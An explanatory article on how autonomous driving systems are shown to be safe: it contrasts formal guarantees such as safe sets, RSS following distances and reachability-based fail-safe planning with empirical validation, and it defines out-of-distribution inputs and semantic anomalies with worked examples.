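# Formal guarantees and empirical validation for unusual and misread scenes in autonomous driving perception

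## How a driving system perceives, and the two kinds of safety evidence

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a person. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, lists the tasks that make up driving: steering, speeding up and slowing down, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users.

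There are two main kinds of evidence that a driving system is safe. A formal guarantee is a proof that a property (such as "no collision with the car ahead") holds for every case in a stated set, under stated assumptions. Empirical validation is evidence from the system's observed behaviour on a finite sample of drives, simulations or images. Engineers can supply proofs for many physical dangers, but they mostly rely on testing and statistics when safety depends on reading an unusual scene correctly.

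Two examples illustrate the difference. In the first, the car ahead brakes. In the second, a roadside billboard has a large photograph of a stop sign.

### From sensors to brakes

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a chain of separate software modules between the sensors and the actuators (the motors and valves that steer and brake). Here is one pass through that chain for the braking car, with invented but ordinary numbers. The automated vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h).

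1. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and closing speed with radio waves. At this stage there is no "car" anywhere in the data.
2. Perception software combines the measurements into a model of the surroundings, with a list of objects and often a map of free space. The list now includes a car in the same lane, 32 m ahead, moving at 22 m/s and slowing by 4 m/s every second.
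3. Prediction software estimates what other road users will do. If the car ahead keeps slowing at that rate, it will stop after another 22² / (2 × 4) = 60.5 m.
4. The planner computes a path and a speed. With half a second of delay and then braking at 5 m/s², the automated vehicle needs 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 m to stop, which leaves a gap of 32 + 60.5 − 75 = 17.5 m.
5. The controller converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

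The planner in this chain has no access to the images. It works with the state, meaning positions, speeds and similar quantities. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of planning methods, separate the two in a pair of equations, which in simplified form are:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

y(k) = h(x(k))

Here k counts time steps, x is the state, u is the steering and braking commands, and y is the observation, meaning the sensor measurements. The function f describes how the vehicle moves, and h describes how the sensors respond. In the survey, x is the vehicle's own state, but the same distinction between state and observation applies to its estimates of other cars. The system has only y, so perception must infer x from it, and any error in that inference goes into the plan.

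For the braking car, this error is a number whose effect is easy to calculate. If perception overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 2 m/s, that car is actually travelling at 20 m/s and stops after 50 m, so the final gap shrinks from 17.5 m to 7 m. The cars end up uncomfortably close but don't crash, and an engineer who knows the largest possible error can build in enough margin.

The billboard showing a stop sign causes a different kind of error. Perception might output "stop sign, 40 m ahead, 3 m to the right of the lane", and both distances could be accurate to the centimetre. The mistake is treating the picture as an instruction to traffic, and no margin on the distance will fix that. A map of known signs would catch this case, but the check fails when a road crew puts up a real temporary sign that the map lacks.

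Ullrich and colleagues place this kind of problem at the second of three levels of "situation awareness" described by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. They compare two scenes in which perception finds a similar stretch of free road. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other is a street just after lessons have ended, with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other. Children may step out between parked cars on the street, so a speed that suits the motorway could be far too high there. In January 2026 they judged that human drivers were still better at combining such cues.

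### Designs in which the state never appears

In a modular design, engineers can inspect the state because one module must pass it to the next. An end-to-end design replaces the chain of modules with a single neural network trained to map sensor data to a driving path or control commands. The network may encode something equivalent to "car, 32 m ahead", but not necessarily in a variable that a person could find and read.

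Many designs fall in between, and Ullrich and colleagues sort them by what passes between their internal stages. NMP, from 2019, produces explicit 3D detections and motion forecasts in the course of planning. MILE, from 2022, passes on latent variables, which are numbers whose meaning is set only by training. Others use "queries", through which a later stage retrieves information from an earlier one. Queries are partway between explicit and latent.

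The main argument for end-to-end training is performance. In a modular system, errors compound from one module to the next, each module discards information that a later one might have used, and engineers tune each module to its own target instead of to good driving. But end-to-end systems are harder to interpret, debug and verify, and Ullrich and colleagues add that early ones were more sensitive to changes in their input data. They found that modular designs still dominated in deployed vehicles, with hybrids emerging at Tesla and the British company Wayve.

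According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task, and Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the modular approach had been much easier to debug, but said "codifying human values was really difficult".

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, keeps more of the structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, their meanings and embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise the input for later stages). A second component, a vision-language model trained on images and text, handles complicated scenes. Waymo (2026) likens the pair to fast and slow thinking, with the fast part responsible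 for real-time control. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argued that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk because even the largest models hallucinate and a car on the road can't simply retry. Some caution seems reasonable because he was talking about competitors, but his engineering argument is still valid.

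This matters for proofs because their assumptions must refer to something the system produces. For example, engineers can assume that the estimated distance is within half a metre of the true distance only if the system estimates distance. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fixed interfaces between modules let engineers check each module separately against its specification (the exact statement of what it must do), and that this gets harder as perception, prediction and planning start to feed back into one another. A developer could run a separate object detector next to an end-to-end network and use the detector's output for a safety check, but the proof would then cover the check and not the network's own interpretation of the scene.

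### Hazards, operating limits and safe stops

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Braking hard for a photograph mistaken for a real object is hazardous behaviour. Whether it leads to harm depends on the rest of the scenario, such as whether a lorry is following too closely.

A driving system can misread a scene even when nothing has broken. An older family of standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers the remaining cases, in which every part works as built but the vehicle still behaves dangerously because the specification left something out or performance fell short. Its examples include a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly. The European Commission similarly distinguishes "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions,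 from "operational safety", which explicitly includes false and missed detections. The billboard case and a missed pedestrian are both operational safety problems.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers designed a system to drive, such as types of road, weather, times of day and kinds of traffic. Restricting the ODD is often the easiest safety measure. However, an operator can keep its cars off icy roads more easily than it can keep them away from misleading pictures, because an ODD lists only conditions that somebody thought of in advance, and almost any street might have a billboard.

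When a trip can't continue, the system needs a fallback, a prepared manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. The European Commission defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, lists mechanical breakdown, system failure and departure from the ODD as reasons for needing one. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on automated driving systems on 30 July 2026, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. A proposed amendment on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page that tracks the drafting, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows the vehicle to stop in the lane or on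 the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking spot.

These stopping places are quite different, and stopping in a live lane carries its own risks. A fallback also needs a trigger. A blocked lidar can provide one, but when the system confidently mistakes a photograph of a stop sign for a real one, there is no obvious sign of an error.

In engineering, verification usually means checking that something meets its specification, and validation means checking that the finished system does what people need in real use. Verification can be a set of tests or a proof, and when it is a proof it is called *formal* verification. ISO's standard puts the verification of sensing, planning and actuation under known scenarios, and calls for validation results on unknown ones. Both are necessary. For example, if a sign detector's specification is "report every visible stop sign within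 60 m", a detector that also reports the billboard may pass verification. Engineers would discover that the specification was wrong when they validated the detector on real streets.

### Three forms of assurance

Claims about safety become easier to compare once they are in one of three forms. For the braking car:

- *For every case in set X, under assumptions A, P holds.* For every starting gap and pair of speeds in X, if the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and perception errors stay within stated limits, the automated vehicle does not hit it.
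- *P holds with probability at least 1 minus ε, under A.* The automated vehicle avoids a collision with probability at least 99.9% (so ε is 0.001), if perception errors follow the same distribution as in the data used to set the bound.
- *P held in n trials.* The automated vehicle avoided a collision in all 10,000 simulated braking events.

The first is the formal guarantee. One counterexample inside X, with A true, would show that the proof contains a mistake. If A is false on a given day, the proof is still valid but gives no protection. The second allows failures but limits how often they occur. It mixes the two kinds of evidence, because the bound is proved, but the numbers in it and the grounds for believing A usually come from data. The third is a record of what happened. It supports a prediction about the next trial only if we also assume that trial resembles the earlier ones.

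Stanford University's computer science course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* covers much of the same material, starting from the basics. It introduces system modeling and how to specify the properties to check, then covers falsification (deliberately searching for failures) and estimating the probability of failure. It ends with formal methods, including reachability analysis, which computes every state a vehicle could get into. A falsification search is very informative if it finds a crash. If it finds nothing, the result is a statement of the third form, although a clever search provides stronger evidence than the same number of random trials.

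Proofs are stronger evidence than tests, but engineers still rely on tests, mostly because of scale. Stanford AI Lab's *Black box safety validation* explains that methods which use knowledge of a system's internals can give high confidence, but do not scale to the large neural networks used in practice. Treating the system as a black box gives up the formal guarantee but makes testing feasible. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) likewise notes that complexity often rules out formal verification. Real-world tests can also be too dangerous during development, so engineers turn to simulation.

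The billboard fits the third form easily, because testers can show the system 10,000 billboards and count its mistakes. The second form requires a reason to think that next year's billboards will resemble this year's. The first form requires defining X, the set of all scenes in which a stop sign is only a picture, precisely enough for a proof to cover every scene in it.

### The survey's finding

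Zheng and colleagues examined this division in research on contingency planning, which prepares for events that may or may not happen, such as a neighbouring car cutting in, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, or a tyre bursting. Some of the methods they review are reactive, responding once the system has detected the event, while others are proactive. A proactive planner might follow an initial stretch of path that is safe whether or not a neighbouring driver cuts in, and commit to one continuation only when that driver's intention becomes clear.

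Their classification table has a row for each source of trouble and a column for each of these two approaches. The external sources are static hazards, interacting road users, hidden areas, and "semantic and OOD anomalies". Out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the model's training data, and a semantic anomaly is a scene whose context changes what its parts mean for driving. The internal sources are failures of sensors and localisation, and faults in the actuators or the vehicle's dynamics. The table labels each method F (formal), P (probabilistic), or E (empirical or heuristic).

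Formal methods are common in the physical rows. Many rely on safe sets, which are collections of states from which the vehicle can always avoid the failure. But the row for static hazards includes several P entries, and the row for hidden areas has both P and E entries. None of the four entries in the row for semantic and OOD anomalies is F.

All four are P, which doesn't quite fit the statement in the survey's abstract that such anomalies "rely heavily on empirical validation". The main text's "empirical or probabilistic" is a better summary. The strength of a P also depends on what is bounded. For instance, a bound on how often an alarm misses an odd scene is much weaker than a bound on how often the vehicle misunderstands one.

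Zheng and colleagues call this division the "Verification Gap". Researchers can rigorously guarantee that a vehicle will respect physical constraints, but their methods mostly work on the vehicle's state and assume that errors in estimating it stay within bounds. Zheng and colleagues find no equivalent formal framework for interpreting complex scenes correctly. The proofs also often assume perfectly known equations of motion and bounded disturbances, and combining the proofs with the uncertainty of a real perception system is, according to the survey, still an open problem.

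The survey's framework may make the gap look simpler than it is. Zheng and colleagues define a contingency as a "known unknown", an event whose type the designers know in advance but whose timing they can't know. Formally, it is a switch between modes on a fixed list, such as "clear" and "blocked". The framework can handle a picture of a stop sign if somebody has put it on the list, but it has no mode for an object that nobody foresaw.

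It is also a survey of planning research, and the letters are Zheng and colleagues' judgements about published methods. Four entries are too few to support any percentage, and a row without an F doesn't show that a formal method is impossible. Zheng and colleagues also did not audit vehicles in service. They mention one production system, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for its duplicated brakes and steering, which protect against a failed component but not against a misread sign.

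## What a verified safe set proves about physical hazards

Many of the formal methods in Zheng and colleagues' table rely on safe sets. For physical hazards, the failure these methods aim to prevent is usually a collision.

A car can be clear of obstacles and still be unable to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, with no room to swerve, and its brakes slow it by 4 m/s every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m to stop, so if it is only 30 m from the wall, it will hit it even under full braking. The safe set for this car is every combination of distance to the wall d and speed v in which d is at least v²/8.

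### Why checking one step is enough

The technical name for a safe set is a control-invariant set. In a simplified version of the definition that Zheng and colleagues give, a set S is control-invariant if:

for every state x in S, there is a permitted action u such that f(x, u) is also in S.

S must also contain no collision states. Safety then follows by induction. The vehicle starts in S. If it is in S at step k, some permitted action keeps it in S at step k + 1, and the controller takes that action. The vehicle therefore stays in S at every later step and never collides.

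For the wall, the action is braking. As the car brakes, its distance d to the wall and its stopping distance v²/8 shrink at the same rate, so d stays at least v²/8 until the car stops. The car then stays in the set because it doesn't move.

Real vehicles also meet gusts, bumps and other drivers, which engineers add to the equation of motion as a disturbance w. The controller has to act before it knows w, so the condition becomes stricter and requires a single action that keeps the next state in S for every w within a stated bound. Some methods include another driver's steering and braking in w, so their proofs cover even a driver who is trying to cause a crash.

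### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the smallest gap at which one car can follow another and still stop in time if the lead car suddenly brakes. The derivation compares where the two cars come to rest in the worst case:

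- During its response time ρ, the following car may still be speeding up at a rate a. Starting from speed v, it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
- It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and covers at most (v + aρ)² / 2b before it stops.
- The lead car, travelling at speed w, brakes at a rate of at most B, so it covers at least w² / 2B.

The gap at the start must make up the difference:

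D = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

If the result is negative, D is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as B is at least b. Once the following car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose two cars are both travelling at 20 m/s. The following car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The following car covers 10 + 0.25 m while responding and at most 21² / 8 = 55.1 m while braking. The lead car covers at least 20² / 16 = 25 m before it stops. The safe distance is the difference, about 40.4 m.

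Now suppose that perception can overestimate the lead car's speed by up to 0.5 m/s and the gap by up to 1 m. A car reported at 20 m/s may really be doing 19.5 m/s, in which case it stops after 23.8 m instead of 25 m. Adding the extra metre for the gap brings the required distance to about 42.6 m. The guarantee survives the error at a cost of 2.2 m of road, provided that the error limits are true. (Engineers can estimate such limits from recorded data, although the guarantee then becomes probabilistic.)

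Correcting the speed or enlarging the gap cannot account for a lead car that the software has not detected. The software calculates D only for vehicles on its list, so if the lead car is missing, the formula puts no constraint on the following car. To cover this case, engineers would have to add a separate assumption about detection rather than the size of an error, such as "every vehicle within 100 m is on the list".

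### Using the set to limit a controller

The following-distance rule can run as a filter between the planner and the brakes. One common way to build such a filter is a control barrier function, a formula h that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the two cars above, leaving out the response time to keep the arithmetic short, a suitable h is:

h = gap + w²/16 − v²/8

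This is the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a halt now, the lead car at 8 m/s² and the following car at 4 m/s². The filter allows a command only if h will not fall too fast. The usual condition is that the rate of change of h stays at or above −αh, where α is a positive constant the designer chooses. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

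In the filter calculation below, both cars travel at 20 m/s, α is 1 per second, and the lead car is assumed to brake as hard as it can.

| Gap | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | Hold speed or slow down |
| 35 m | 10 m | Brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or more |

A larger α makes the filter step in later and more sharply. The filter itself needs very little computing, but somebody must first find a valid h. For two cars on a straight road, h follows from the stopping distances. Once steering and tyre forces matter, h may have no convenient formula.

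### Working backwards from a collision

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the safe set by numerically solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. It models an encounter as a game between the automated car and a driver who is trying to hit it. For every state, the method calculates a value V, the separation that results if both sides play perfectly. If V is negative, the other driver can force a collision. The safe set consists of the states where V is positive.

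Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) tried this on a full-size test car in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. They described the two vehicles with seven numbers, including their relative position, heading and speeds. Even a coarse grid over these numbers has about ten million points, and the calculation took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor. An eighth number with nine grid values would make the grid nine times larger, so the method suits a pair of cars much better than a busy junction.

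Once the table exists, the car only has to look up values, which it did 100 times a second. When V fell to a small safety buffer, the controller had to choose steering and braking that would keep V from falling further, whatever the other driver did. Among the permitted actions, it picked the one closest to the planned path.

In the main experiment, an automated car and a virtual car started side by side and had to swap lanes, at an average of about 8 m/s. A person steered the virtual car with a joystick, sometimes carelessly into the automated car's path, and the automated car received the virtual car's exact position. Leung and colleagues compared their controller with one that only followed the planned path and one that switched to the strongest evasive action when danger was near. Their controller was almost as safe as the switching controller and nearly as smooth as the path-following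 one.

However, V dropped below zero in every case, which should not happen under the theory. In one run it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 in a few tenths of a second, and −0.3 corresponds to 30 cm of overlap against a perfect adversary. The car still avoided collisions because the human driver was not a perfect adversary. Leung and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the steering. In their model, the front wheels could take any angle instantly, but the real wheels needed about two seconds to turn from one extreme to the other.

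In effect, the proof was about a car with faster steering.

The experiments also showed why covering every possible movement of the other car is useful. In a simulation, a simpler controller assumed that the other driver would keep the same speed and heading. When that driver curved into the lane instead, the two cars collided. The reachability-based controller avoided the crash.

### A stopping manoeuvre always in reserve

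Traffic varies too much for engineers to compute every safe set in advance, so online verification computes them during the drive. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports tests of an early version on a car at Carnegie Mellon University. The method checked that the space the car might occupy never overlapped the space other road users might occupy, given the modelled uncertainties and behaviours.

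A check of this kind can reject a plan and leave the car with nothing to do instead. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, a doctoral thesis written with BMW, closes this hole by always keeping a verified fail-safe trajectory in memory. Each planning cycle has four steps:

1. The software computes a reachable set for every detected road user, meaning all the places it could get to by moving legally, with an allowance for measurement error.
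2. It computes a safe set for the automated car, made up of states from which the car can stop behind the vehicle ahead or swerve clear of it.
3. It finds the last point on the planned path that is still in the safe set. From there it looks for a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the reachable sets and ends in a safe state, such as standing still in the lane.
4. If it finds one, the car may drive the planned path up to that point. If not, the car carries out the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

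The proof is again an induction. The car starts with a valid fail-safe trajectory, and each cycle either replaces it with another valid one or uses it. The proof doesn't depend on how good the normal planner is, so a developer could let a neural network propose the paths.

A verified safe set guarantees that the car will not cause a collision while other road users obey the modelled traffic rules. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) also describes the aim as not causing collisions. A car that has stopped in its lane counts as safe because the law requires the driver behind to stop too, although that driver may still hit it.

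### Tests on a track and in Munich traffic

In August 2018 Pek ran 127 tests over two days on a fenced BMW site, at up to 15 m/s. The car detected foam dummies with its own sensors, while moving cars and pedestrians were simulated. For some tests Pek wrote a deliberately bad planner that weaved, picked random speeds and ignored obstacles. In one run the car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car. After seven seconds the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped the car just in front of the dummy. In another run, the car swerved into the next lane. The thesis reports that the fail-safe trajectories kept the car safe in all the driving experiments.

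These runs are useful because the theorem covers a mathematical model, while the car ran a C++ and Python prototype that had not been formally verified. But the car drove slowly, and the only physical obstacles were stationary.

A second study used real traffic. In March 2019 a person drove a 17 km route between Munich and Unterschleißheim while the car recorded its surroundings. Pek later ran the method on the recordings, treating the driver's current steering and speed input as the plan for the next six seconds. On the 21-minute drive with the most interventions, the software approved 6,056 of 6,157 plans. Pek checked the other 101 by hand.

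| Why the check failed | Cases | Pek's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Large uncertainty in the perceived surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | False alarm |
| Optimisation software failed | 14 | False alarm |
| Another vehicle drove off the map into a parking area | 7 | False alarm |

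The intervention rate of 1.6%, which Pek describes as low, is a rate per check, and the software made almost five checks a second. The 101 failures come to nearly five per minute, although many belonged to the same event. Slightly more than half were false alarms, and the longest of these would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in under two seconds.

The thesis also reports no missed dangers among the approved plans, but this shows less than it seems to because Pek defined "safe" as satisfying the specification the software had just checked.

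### Hidden road users

A parked van can hide a pedestrian from all of the car's sensors. Engineers can still cover this case in the proof by assuming that someone is there. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a change from a "clear" to a "blocked" mode, in which the car's dynamics stay the same but fewer states are acceptable. In the Munich study, Pek's software placed imaginary obstacles at the limits of the sensors' view, 150 m ahead and 100 m to the side.

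A car that responds in 0.5 s, brakes at 4 m/s² and can see 30 m of clear road must drive no faster than about 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) to stop within that distance.

A van close to the lane is harder, because a pedestrian could step out from behind it at any moment. If the car must always be able to stop before the van's far corner, it can drive at up to 9.1 m/s when the corner is 15 m away, but only 4.6 m/s (17 km/h) at 5 m. Driving like this past every parked van would be very slow. Designers therefore assume limits on how a hidden pedestrian behaves, such as a maximum walking speed or that people don't step in front of moving cars.

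Pek's rules include that second assumption, and one recorded scene shows the difficulty. A man walking along the pavement while looking at his phone crossed in front of the car. The method handled the scene because Pek had lifted the rule against crossing for this pedestrian in advance. The thesis suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. That module would have to detect that the man was distracted, so the physical proof would depend on reading the scene correctly.

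Traffic lights raise a similar problem. Pek's prototype can treat a red light as a stationary obstacle and a green light as empty space, so the same proof can cover stopping at a junction. If perception reports a red light that is being carried on a truck, the software will correctly prove that the car can stop for it, but the proof doesn't establish whether the light applies to the car.

### What the proofs assume

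The proofs above depend on five main assumptions:

- **Dynamics.** The vehicle moves as the equations describe. Leung and colleagues' steering model broke this one.
- **Friction.** The tyres can deliver the assumed braking. If the following car in the RSS example can manage only 3 m/s² on a wet road, and the lead car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance grows from 40.4 m to about 58.8 m.
- **Disturbances.** The car stays within a known distance of its planned path. Pek measured a position error of up to 2.25 m on the track, and acknowledges that errors like this could cause a collision even when the planned trajectory is safe.
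- **Other road users.** They stay within the modelled limits. Pek assumes that they drive legally. Leung and colleagues allow hostile driving, but assume that the other car has no more speed or lasting control than the automated one.
- **State error.** Every relevant object is on the list, and its measured position and speed are within the stated bounds. Pek's bounds came from the standard deviations that the tracking software calculated. If an interval extends one standard deviation either way and the errors follow a normal distribution, it will miss the true value about a third of the time.

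Critics can reasonably call such proofs brittle, because a small violation may remove the whole guarantee. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) credits formal methods with covering an entire space of scenarios in a suitably simplified model, but rates them below both simulation and road tests for realism.

One response is to widen the bounds and watch for violations. If Pek's software detects a road user breaking a traffic rule, it stops assuming that the road user will obey that rule. To account for tracking errors, Pek tried building the fail-safe path from 16,000 short manoeuvres whose possible deviations had been calculated beforehand. Allowing for these deviations made the paths wider, and they sometimes crossed the edge of the road.

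Pek also argues that the method can compensate for poor perception data, and sums this up as "garbage in, safety out". The method can do this when the software receives an estimate of how poor the data are. In the Munich study, for example, the software rejected 18 plans because of large uncertainties. But the method can't compensate for an object that perception has missed without reporting any uncertainty.

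### Do the proofs make cars too cautious?

Da (2022) argues in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* that planners are too conservative when they avoid a vehicle's whole reachable set, meaning everywhere it could go. Suppose an automated car wants to overtake a slower car in the next lane. The slower car might stay in its lane or change lanes, and within a few seconds its reachable set covers both lanes. No single path avoids that set, so the automated car brakes and stays behind. A human driver knows that the slower car can't block both lanes at once, and gets ready to use whichever one stays open.

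Da's alternative is to verify a strategy, which assigns a path to each possible future. Each path must avoid collisions in its own future, and the paths for two futures must be identical until the car has had time to tell those futures apart.

The proof is short. At any moment, several futures may fit what the car has seen so far. By the second condition, the paths for these futures are still the same, so the car can follow the shared path without knowing which future is real. It therefore follows the path for the real future, which is collision-free by the first condition. Da reports that a planner built on this idea completed simulated left turns and merges that older kinds of planners could not complete, and that it was also safer.

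Hamilton-Jacobi methods also account for later reactions, but they can still be overcautious. In Leung and colleagues' tests, the other driver could make the automated car swerve just by keeping slightly to one side of their own lane, because the other car in the model could change direction instantly.

However, proofs do not always require unusual caution. The 40.4 m gap in the RSS example is about two seconds, roughly the legal minimum in Germany according to Pek. Pek also tested an adaptive cruise control with 31 people in a driving simulator. They felt significantly safer with the verified version in four of five scenarios, and rated it significantly more comfortable in three.

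Da seems right to object that avoiding every reachable set is sufficient for safety but not necessary. But a strategy works only if the car can keep observing. Da accepts that a car that loses its sensors after planning would need a fixed path that avoids everything, and that such a path may not exist. Da's proof also starts from the objects that perception has reported, so it doesn't cover any that perception missed.

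### Gates, chains and floodwater

In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 driverless cars after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times) describes the crashes as minor and gives no cause. Without a known cause, it is unclear whether a proof would have prevented them, even though solid, stationary objects are the simplest case for a safe set.

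Whether a verified safety filter could have prevented a collision with a gate or chain depends on what went wrong. If the software located a gate correctly but the planner drove too close, the filter could have stopped the car. If the software misjudged the gate's position by a limited amount, a larger margin might have been enough. But a thin chain may return very few laser points. If the software left the chain off its list of objects or classified it as harmless, the filter would have had nothing to avoid.

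In April 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads, according to the filing quoted by the Los Angeles Times. One car had entered a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on further software safeguards. A following-distance rule doesn't address this hazard because it has no variable for water depth.

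## Out-of-distribution inputs and semantic anomalies defined

Engineers may describe a flooded road, a foggy night, an unfamiliar animal and a stop sign on a billboard all as "out-of-distribution", although they cause trouble in different ways. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the term has no generally agreed definition. The differences between these cases matter because limiting the car's position or speed protects it in some of them but not in others.

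### How the data can change

Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector on small patches of camera images. Let x be a patch and y its correct label, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The training examples follow a joint distribution P_train(x, y), which describes how often each combination of patch and label occurs. The patches recorded on the road and their correct labels follow P_test(x, y). A distribution shift is a difference between these two distributions.

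A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that label y is correct for patch x, and p(x | y) describes what patches with label y look like. Each type of shift changes a different factor.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian in the dark, but the model does worse because its training data included few dark images.

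In a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same. This happens when a developer deploys the pedestrian detector in a country that has more pedestrians but where they look much the same. Suppose a blurred shape is twice as likely in a patch with a pedestrian as in one without. If 10% of the training patches contain pedestrians, the shape is a pedestrian with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. If half the patches in the new country contain pedestrians, the probability rises to about 67%. A detector that still relies on the old frequencies will dismiss too many of these shapes.

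In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, y might be the permitted action at a junction. In most of the United States a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City this is generally illegal. The permitted action can therefore differ between two identical images, and more training images from places that allow the turn won't help in New York City.

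*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines label shift with the same formula but illustrates it with a new class. Electric scooters are a real example. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that many detection datasets lack them, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. In the formula, the frequency of "scooter rider" has simply risen from zero. This is much worse in practice than a change in the number of pedestrians, which a developer can correct for by reweighting the detector's existing outputs, because the detector has no output for scooter riders.

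### Where a particular model is competent

Distribution shifts concern populations of images, so they help predict a model's average performance but not whether it will read the next image correctly. Sinha and colleagues therefore also consider a model's domain of competence, the inputs on which we can trust its predictions.

A rare input can fall outside this domain even when P_train and P_test are identical. Suppose one road scene in 100,000 contains a certain oddity, and a developer collects 100,000 training scenes at random from exactly the roads where the car will drive. The probability that none of them contains the oddity is:

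(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

There is therefore more than a one-in-three chance that the developer's training data contains no example of it. If the model fails on every such scene, its overall error rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points, too little for an ordinary accuracy test to detect. But a fleet that passes a million scenes a day would encounter the oddity about ten times.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult situations. Automated filters cut these to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the original miles. The selected scenes include animals and furniture on the road. They all came from Waymo's normal driving, so a model could fail on them without any change in the roads or the weather.

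The definition of a rare scene is partly a matter of choice. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset of "long-tail" scenes, some of which its creators selected by frequency alone, with an 80% cumulative cut-off. Daytime scenes made up 88% of the data, so night driving counted as long-tail. This rule puts ordinary night driving in the same category as unusual hazards, such as a sofa on a motorway.

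Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, offer a more exact version of competence. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. Another network trained on the same data would have a different scope. To show why they prefer this to "in-distribution", they brightened a set of test images in steps. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the images became out-of-distribution, but each prediction was either right or wrong.

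The definition is much cleaner, but Ω(x) is unknown while the car is driving, so engineers can measure a model's scope on labelled test data but have to estimate it on the road. What counts as "right" also depends on the task. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) requires only acceptable accuracy, and Sinha and colleagues suggest judging a model by its effect on the whole system. For example, a detector that mistakes a bus for a truck is wrong, but the car will probably still brake for it.

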